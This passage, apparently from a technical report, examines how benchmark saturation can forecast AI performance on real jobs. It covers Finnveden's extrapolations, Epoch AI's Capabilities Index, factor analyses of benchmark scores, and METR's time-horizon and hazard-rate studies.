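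He expected that developers could adapt a model with near-optimal scores to these jobs quite easily, though the rollout could still take years. In terms of the delay formula, he treated the office tasks as no harder than the benchmarks, so only adaptation and rollout would add delay.

He was much more cautious about other work. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, and he thought that even perfect scores would give little direct evidence about making long-term plans, understanding particular people deeply or producing new scientific ideas. His best guess was that such a model would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks and would not automate most of the economy.

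To reason about these longer tasks, he used another idea from Cotra's draft. The effective horizon length of a task is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse at it, not the time a person needs to do it. For predicting text, the horizon is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task where it takes days to see whether a strategy works, it might be 100,000 times as long. In the central model, Cotra assumes that matching people takes about the same number of parameters at every horizon, and that only the computation needed for training rises, in proportion to the horizon. If so, near-optimal scores on short language tasks would show roughly how large a model has to be for long tasks too, but training it for them could take 100,000 times as much computation.

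Finnveden's curves approached the ceiling close to Cotra's median parameter count, and he counted this as some evidence for her estimate. This can't be strong evidence, because her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters, a factor of about three million. Finnveden also wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

### What a human-level score measures

A natural language processing researcher objected in the comments that human-level scores on these datasets are a weak standard. People label the questions out of context, with no business reason to prefer one reading to another, and they often disagree on the harder ones.

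Suppose that a dataset has 80 clear questions and 20 with two defensible answers, and that the reference answer to each of the 20 was in effect chosen at random. A careful person would score about 90, and so would a model that understands the clear questions and picks either defensible answer to the rest. That score is the noise ceiling, but the benchmark doesn't measure how the model would handle an ambiguous case when something depended on it. In such a case, a member of staff at the housing association would phone the tenant. The researcher thinks that reaching human level on such a test shows that the people were unreliable, not that the model is reliable. Fine-tuned models had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE, and the researcher concluded that the benchmark had more or less reached its limits.

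The researcher also thought that Finnveden's office tasks were much harder than choosing one of a few labels. A customer service agent has to look up and change information in the company's systems at every turn of the conversation. A company that has built an interface clean enough for a model to use could often give its customers a web page instead.

Finnveden replied that models would be much better than people at most things before they were better at everything, and that the earlier milestone was the one that mattered. He gave chess as an example. Computers beat people in the 1990s, but he believed people were still better in some positions, because teams of people and computers did better than computers alone. Anyone who waited for computers to be better in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late.

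He considered an error rate of 0.1% to 1% good enough for all his office tasks. He also suspected that a score of 90% on most of these benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary interactions, because designers had selected hard and ambiguous questions. On the example curve, going from 90% to 99% takes nearly nine months of progress. The researcher disagreed, arguing that designers select questions that are convenient and leave room for measurable progress, and that five minutes of playing with models that scored high on MultiNLI, an older inference dataset, had shown they were broken.

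Neither of them had error rates from ordinary use, which could have settled the matter. Finnveden conceded that nobody would automate a job by describing it to a very powerful model and adding ten examples, and that specifying the problem would still take work.

### What later models scored

In April 2022, Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. He kept the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone. PaLM's average score was right on the trend. It scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, on it for common sense and reading, and below it on passage completion, pronoun resolution and factual questions. It also made impressive gains on ANLI.

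Finnveden did not attach much importance to this success, because the weights in the average were arbitrary. Two years of better training methods should also have lifted PaLM above a trend drawn from 2020 models. Allowing for that, he thought PaLM looked more like a result below the trend.

The scaling laws themselves also needed correcting. Research on DeepMind's model Chinchilla had shown that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. For an update in 2023, Finnveden therefore switched to Chinchilla's formula for the part of the loss that training can remove:

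removable loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the terms for model size and amount of text are 0.06 and 0.25. By this formula, four fifths of GPT-3's removable loss came from too little training text and one fifth from its limited size. Developers could reach a given loss with less computation by training on more text relative to model size, so the new curves predicted faster progress than the old ones.

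By then OpenAI had released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers only four of the more than twenty benchmarks Finnveden used. The table compares GPT-4's scores on those four with his updated trend. ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. DROP tests reading and arithmetic.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's share of the way from chance to 100% | Compared with the trend |
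|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 95.3% | 94% | as expected |
| ARC | 85.2% | 96.3% | 95% | above |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 87.5% | 75% | below |
| DROP | 64.1 | 80.9 | 81% | below |

So by March 2023 a model had reached near-optimal performance on ARC and on HellaSwag, where Brown and colleagues give human accuracy as 95.6%. GPT-4's score on WinoGrande would be near-optimal only if the highest achievable score were as low as about 92%. GPT-4 clearly had room to improve on DROP, where a system built for that benchmark had already scored 88.4.

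Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 65 times as many as GPT-3's. Two of the four benchmarks therefore reached near-optimal scores within a hundredfold increase in computation, although Finnveden had estimated that the whole set would need at least a thousandfold increase. The other two did not, and the average of the four was again on the trend. In the discussion of the update, he read his main graph as placing an average of 90% about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

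The evidence on office work from that time is thinner. Routine coding was on Finnveden's list, and GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 on 70% of about 5,200 user prompts. Still, OpenAI warned that the model made up facts, made reasoning errors and was less capable than people in many real-world situations. None of the exams and benchmarks in the report required it to book a venue or correct a customer's account.

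Finnveden's claim was conditional on near-optimal performance on nearly all the benchmarks, so GPT-4 doesn't refute it. But anyone who predicted dependable assistants based on when models mastered HellaSwag would have expected them too soon. GDPval, the later benchmark of office tasks, is closer to what he had in mind. Burnham takes its saturation to mean that people can now hand over self-contained pieces of work. This fits the research assistant's tasks on the list fairly well, but it fits customer service less well, because the model has to act in a company's own systems while a customer waits.

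### Two tests of the method

Two groups of models and four benchmarks are a small sample for judging a forecasting method. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a similar method on 36 model sizes from 11 recent model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of computing power. The benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. In each back-test, the researchers hid the scores of the models with the lowest loss, fitted a sigmoid to the remaining scores and compared its predictions with the hidden ones.

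The predictions of a benchmark's overall score one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average. Around a score of 90%, an error of that size shifts the date by two to four months on the example curve. However, the errors grew with distance, and Finnveden had extrapolated over three to six orders of magnitude. A steep rise is also hard to predict with this method when every known model scores poorly.

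Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. Forecasting performance on one particular job is at least as hard, because the job has no earlier scores to fit a curve to.

Alyssa Vance had run a simpler test in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022). She checked whether tasks that improve a lot from a small model to a medium one also improve a lot from the medium model to a large one. She compared successive gains across the tasks in BIG-Bench and MMLU for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and for PaLM. The correlation was always close to zero. For PaLM on BIG-Bench, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variance in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

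This sounds like the opposite of Epoch AI's result, but the two are compatible. Take five imaginary tasks that all follow the example curve exactly, with no luck involved, and differ only in difficulty. Each new model is 10 points more able than the last:

| Score of the small model | First gain (points) | Second gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 1.2% | 8.8 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 40 |
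| 50% | 40 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

The first gain explains only 7% of the variance in the second, even though anyone who knew the curve could predict every score. A large gain may come in the middle of a task's rise or near its end, and a forecaster needs to know the current score as well as the latest gain to tell which.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with log odds, a scale on which an S-curve becomes a straight line, and still found no correlation. If some tasks inherently improve faster than others, the gains should be positively correlated on that scale. If luck dominates, they should be negatively correlated, since a lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain larger and the second smaller. Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out every time.

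The writer Gwern replied that comparing so few models amounts to a single observation, however many tasks are covered, because each model has different strengths and weaknesses. Another commenter pointed out that the smaller models' MMLU scores were about the same as random guessing, so the differences between them were mostly noise. Epoch AI likewise attributes earlier findings of unpredictability to the small number of models studied. Using a longer series of models, it found that performance on individual tasks was significantly more predictable than chance.

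## Epoch's index: placing many benchmarks on one scale

A curve for a single benchmark stops being useful once models reach that benchmark's ceiling. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by joining many benchmarks together, so that new, hard ones can measure models that have reached the ceiling of old, easy ones. Their method doesn't need to know how much text and computation went into each model, as Finnveden's did. It needs only a table of scores, from which it jointly estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI keeps the results up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

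### Estimating everything at once

The original table had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of its cells were empty. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to connect one benchmark with another. The fitting procedure starts with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. It predicts every known score from the logistic curve, then adjusts these values to minimize the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates.

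The index connects benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.22, and one model scores 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one. The model's ability is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. A 2023 model tested only on the old benchmark can then be compared with a 2026 model tested only on the new one.

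This works badly if the connecting model scores near 100% on one benchmark and near 0% on the other. Scores of 99% and 1% would put the benchmarks 42 points apart, and scores of 99.9% and 0.1% would put them 63 points apart. A change of less than one percentage point in each score, which a few faulty questions could cause, therefore changes the gap by 21 points. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

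Another problem is that people stop using benchmarks once they are saturated. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuilt version of the index, includes eight old question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on a model released after mid-2024. The index can compare one of these with a 2026 benchmark only through models and benchmarks from the years in between, and errors can build up along the way.

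New benchmarks have the opposite problem. Few models do well on them yet, so most scores are on the flat bottom part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks. A forecaster who relied on such an estimate would expect saturation later than it happens.

Ho and colleagues originally fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 points on the current index. Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. The two models that anchor the current index have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's range describes its position relative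 to them.

An example from Epoch AI shows why a benchmark's saturation date can't be estimated from its difficulty alone. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ability of 150 should score 72% and 59%. By the same curves, models reach 90% on ARC-AGI at an ability of about 156 and on WeirdML at about 173. At its recent growth rate, the index takes well over a year to rise those 17 points.

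### The growth rate and its test

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models grew by 0.55 units a year on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the current index. Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight on the index's trend gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year.

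The estimate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into it. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units. They also looked for signs that developers had trained models for the benchmarks they report. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on ones developers don't report, but the difference was equal to less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant.

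To test the method as a forecasting tool, the researchers fitted a straight line to the abilities of the best models up to September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line ended slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a cutoff just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a new record afterward was a reasoning model, so this was close to the worst case for the method. When they included data from before 2023, the estimated growth rate fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast missed by more.

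Detecting such an acceleration as it happens would be useful. Applied retrospectively, the researchers' detection method dates one to April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But in simulated data with steady growth, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The data also don't show how scores behave near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation. Finnveden had to choose between the same two shapes with data from eight models, and the choice is still unresolved with data from more than a hundred others.

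### From school arithmetic to competition mathematics

Two benchmarks with known saturation dates can illustrate the scale. GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice problems for a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists each model's ability and its score on each benchmark. Averaging the abilities of the models that scored between 45% and 55% on a benchmark gives a rough estimate of its difficulty. Seven models scored in that range on each of these two benchmarks.

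| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated difficulty | 109.2 | 137.0 |
| First listed model above 90% | GPT-4 (92%) | GPT-5 (91%) |
| Ability of that model | 125.7 | 149.6 |
| Release date | March 2023 | August 2025 |

The competition problems are 27.8 points harder. At 14 points a year, models should have needed two years after GPT-4 to do as well on them, which gives March 2025. They actually did so in August 2025, five months later.

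The result looks good because two errors partly cancelled out. GPT-4's ability was 16.5 points above GSM8K's difficulty when it passed 90%, whereas GPT-5 needed to be only 12.7 points above the difficulty of the competition problems, because the curve for those problems is steeper. The actual ability gap between the two models was 23.9 points. That gap would have put the forecast in late November 2024, more than eight months too early.

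The rest of the error comes from the growth rate. The best listed model in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had an ability of 127.6, only two points above the best model 13 months earlier. The best ability then rose by 22 points in the 16 months up to GPT-5, which a forecaster in 2023 would not have expected. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, the 27.8 points would take about three and a half years, so the forecast would be September 2026, about a year too late.

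It was also an easy test, because it relied on the competition benchmark's difficulty, which nobody could have known in 2023 since the benchmark came out in December 2024, and because Epoch AI had used the scores in the table to estimate the abilities.

A published curve for a harder benchmark was less accurate. *A benchmark is a sensor* used Epoch AI's code to estimate the general ability implied by a score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A score of 50% corresponded to 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI put the model's general ability at 167. The post's curve predicts a score of only about 75% for a model at 167.

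Epoch AI published a corrected set of problems in June 2026, so the curve and the score may be based on slightly different versions of the test. The post also warns that its error margins are least reliable near the top and bottom of a benchmark. Still, the simplest explanation is a positive offset, meaning that GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than its general ability predicts. A forecast for Tier 4 based on general ability alone would have given too late a date, and someone who inferred the model's general ability from its Tier 4 score would have overestimated its performance on other tasks.

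### Evidence for a single ability

The predictions of Ho and colleagues account for an average of 81% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These percentages overstate how well the method predicts new scores, because the researchers used the same scores to fit the curves.

The ability number is better tested against something that was not in the table. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both numbers and checked it on the remaining 40%. The ability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. A model's score on GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. So the ability number predicts performance on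 long tasks better than most single benchmarks do.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used the published scores of existing models, rather than training a series of models of increasing size as ordinary scaling laws require. They reduced these scores to a few principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. Within a family of models, these components rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. The researchers could use the components, calculated from scores on simpler benchmarks, to predict performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is encouraging for anyone trying to use a saturated benchmark to predict performance on an untested task.

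Studies of how many abilities underlie benchmark scores usually find one dominant ability. They mainly use factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities (factors) that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied it to twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share, and all the usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported keeping only one.

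### Scores that rise together

Like the common component that Epoch AI found, a dominant factor could reflect either one underlying ability or separate abilities that developers improve together. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which inflates the correlations.

Here is an invented example. A developer releases one model a year for five years. One team works on its translation and another on its chess, and they never share anything. Each skill improves by 10 points a year on average, and each year's result differs from that trend by a random amount, typically 5 points. The yearly trend gives the scores a variance of 200, and the random part adds 25. The correlation between translation and chess is then

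correlation = V(trend) / (V(trend) + V(random)) = 200 / 225 = 0.89

Yet a breakthrough in translation would not improve the chess score. If the translation score came out 10 points above its trend one year, the best forecast for chess would not change. A forecaster already knows that both scores are rising, so the correlation of 0.89 adds nothing. The translation score would help only if deviations from the two trends were correlated, and in this example that correlation is zero.

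Similarly, a benchmark that saturates when expected doesn't change the forecast for the target task, so the link between the two matters only when the benchmark saturates earlier or later than expected.

Removing the trend before looking for factors gets closer to the deviations. Zhu fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505), and removing it lowered that factor's share by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, and so reported this prediction as failed.

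So most of the common factor survives the adjustment, which it would not do in the example of translation and chess. This supports a shared scale, but less strongly than it seems to. The analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and models released on the same day also differ in size. A small model or a low reasoning setting tends to lower many scores at once, which creates a common factor even if a new training method for one task would do nothing for the others.

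The agreement between ability and time horizon should be read with the same caution, because both numbers rise with release date. Part of the 85% would appear even if they had no other connection.

### Evidence for several abilities

Zhu also tested whether extra factors improve predictions. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic benchmarks, such as GDPval, that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, once with one factor and once with three. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, using three factors instead of one lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

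The improvement is small and depends on the prediction method. Three factors did better than one with linear methods, which add up the factors with different weights, but worse with tree methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups above and below some value. The linear methods made smaller errors, so their result deserves more weight. However, they also predicted the eight other benchmarks better with three factors than with one, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. So paid work, at least as these benchmarks imitate it, doesn't seem to need a separate ability, and a single number leaves out some detail about all the tests, not only the economic ones.

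When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a harder test. It would also have more closely matched the situation of a forecaster who has only exam scores and wants to predict performance on a job.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuilt index scores every model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with many steps, and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one ability. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people in the data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats groups of humans as additional test-takers, and most people find the puzzles trivial but score near chance on graduate science, while many models show the opposite pattern.

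Measuring more abilities also requires more data. Only 6% of the cells in that table contain a score, and at first repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities. The researchers had to add two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently from the other six, which shifts the dates when models overtake those groups by months or years.

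To check whether the dominant factor is changing, Krakauer grouped models by period and measured how much of the variance in their scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and the short programming tasks of HumanEval) the first component explained. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If the decline is real, a saturation date in 2026 is weaker evidence about unrelated tasks than one in 2023 was.

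The evidence for it is thin. The last period contains four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation is another possible explanation. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, so later models could differ on it by only a few points, and much of that would be noise. Noise in one benchmark doesn't correlate with scores on the others, so the first component's share would fall as benchmarks saturate, even if the underlying abilities stayed as closely linked as before.

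What these correlations are worth for an individual forecast is clearer from a pair of current benchmarks. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, predicted scores on GPQA Diamond from scores on SWE-bench Verified for 34 models by ten developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the best line was

GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score

For a model that scores 80% on the coding benchmark, this predicts 87% on the science questions. The 95% interval extends 16.2 points on either side, from 71% to above 100%. With a correlation of 0.72, the typical error is only about 30% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every model. The models also came out over 21 months, so part of the correlation comes from scores on both benchmarks rising over time.

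The prediction error varies a lot by developer. When Amin left out one developer at a time and predicted its models' scores from everyone else's, the average error was 9.2 points, but 6.5 for OpenAI and 12.4 for Anthropic. Each additional point on the coding benchmark went with 1.15 more points on the science questions across Google's releases, but only 0.23 across DeepSeek's. These slopes are based on few releases per developer and could change a good deal. For now, they suggest that a forecaster should consider which developer's model saturated the benchmark, especially if the target task is far from that developer's strengths.

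Epoch AI offers a partial remedy: separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model might have an ability of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The software index is the natural starting point for forecasting performance on a programming job, provided the model has scores on at least two software benchmarks. The housing association's repair reports fall outside all three fields, so a forecast for them would have to rely on the general index and an estimated offset.

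### Predicting a score from a description

All these methods need at least a few scores on a task before they can place it on the scale. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models to predict the score on a test from a written description of the test and the planned set-up, with no sample questions. The models could search the literature, except for the papers the descriptions came from. For tests scored by accuracy, the average error was as low as 8.7 percentage points, but only among the predictions in which the models were most confident.

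How much an error of 8.7 percentage points matters depends on the score. On the example curve with a slope of 0.22, if the prediction is 50%, an error of that size in either direction equals 1.6 points of ability, or about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If the prediction is 90%, the true score could be anywhere from 81% to 99%, a range of 13 points of ability, or about 11 months of progress. A description is therefore more useful for estimating when models will get halfway on a task than when they will master it. The repair reports would probably be harder to predict than a research dataset, because a paper about a dataset usually explains how the researchers chose and marked the questions, and somebody has often published results on a similar dataset.

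## Longer tasks and harder steps: METR's time horizons and FrontierMath

A written description usually shows what steps a job involves, which is enough to start adjusting for difficulty, even though it may be a poor basis for predicting a score. A target task can be harder than a saturated benchmark because it has more steps, or because its hardest step is harder than anything in the benchmark. For example, a tenant's repair report might describe six faults in one message, which adds steps, or a leak that three contractors have failed to find, which makes the hardest step harder. Researchers have measured fairly well how much extra steps lower a model's success rate, but the effect of a harder step is mostly guesswork until a model attempts it.

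### A hundred steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of such jobs. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate:

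steps = ln(success rate) / ln(accuracy per step)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps growing exponentially. On the example curve with a slope of 0.22, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 10.5 points of ability, or nine months at 14 points a year. Models would therefore complete tasks with ten times as many steps about nine months later, and tasks with a hundred times as many about a year and a half later.

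Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test how models cope with length alone, without planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

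Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers showed this by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was fully correct, but the models became less accurate as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

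The researchers also measured how many words each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, these results would imply per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95%, 99.94% and 99.81%. All four models would have scored close to 100% on a benchmark of single additions, even though GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

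### Recovering from mistakes

The formula also assumes that a model never fixes a mistake. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five of these errors. Only 0.2% of steps then contain an error that remains unfixed, and the model completes 82% of the 100-step jobs instead of 37%. Better error recovery can therefore let a model complete longer tasks even if its accuracy per step doesn't change, and a benchmark of single steps can't measure that recovery.

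Models have become less likely to keep repeating actions that don't work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation METR, examined transcripts of failed attempts at software tasks. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it abandoned the task too early in 16.

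A model can recover from a mistake only if it finds out that something is wrong. A program that crashes produces an error message, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks without such clear feedback. If a model sends a plumber to fix an electrical fault, the housing association may not find out until the plumber arrives. For work like this, the calculation that assumes no recovery is the safer guide.

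### Measuring tasks in human time

The number of steps in a real task is rarely clear, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its original suite of 170 tasks had 66 that take at most 30 seconds (such as picking out the shell script from four file names), 97 mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. Professionals with relevant skills but no knowledge of the particular task made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.

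Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task length)))

This is the same S-curve that relates ability to score, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour. Human time is especially useful for forecasting because anyone can measure it before a model has tried the task.

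Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, describes the recent pace as about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training with rewards for success) takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computation.

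How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had models and outside contractors work on a few real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One issue, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. No model fully completed it in about 30 attempts. The housing association should therefore time a capable newcomer on its repair reports rather than the person who has sorted them for ten years.

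### From half the tasks to nearly all of them

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for converting a 50% horizon into horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

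success rate = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

If a model has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that models were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

He withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a parameter k for how the risk of failure changes during a task:

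success rate = 0.5^((task length / horizon)^k)

The risk is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The choice of k matters most for short tasks that a model must complete nearly every time, as the following figures show for a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, k = 1 | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
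|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio between those in the two columns. There is hardly any data on 99% horizons. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of progress, so nobody can say with much confidence when models will succeed at a given task almost every time.

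The risk may not even fall during a task. Suppose that models succeed at 90% of hour-long tasks of one kind and 10% of those of another, and that both kinds have constant failure rates. If the two kinds are equally common, the average success rate is 50%. For two-hour tasks the success rates are 81% and 1%, so the average is 41%, not the 25% that a single constant failure rate would give. The risk appears lower in the second hour only because the tasks differ. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this type can't be used to distinguish a falling risk from such a mixture, or even to rule out a rising risk.

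Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model would be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a comparable two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, however, Zhao found that two successes on the same task were more likely than one success on a task twice as long. Either the risk rises as a task goes on, or longer tasks also contain harder work. METR's data fit both explanations, and only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish them. The result disappears in the newer data if the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. It also comes from a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

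Zhao also cites an October 2026 paper in which Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A 50% success rate therefore often means that a model can do about half of the tasks reliably and can't do the others at all, so running it again helps less than it would if its mistakes were independent.

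### Untidy tasks and other fields

Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a scarce resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

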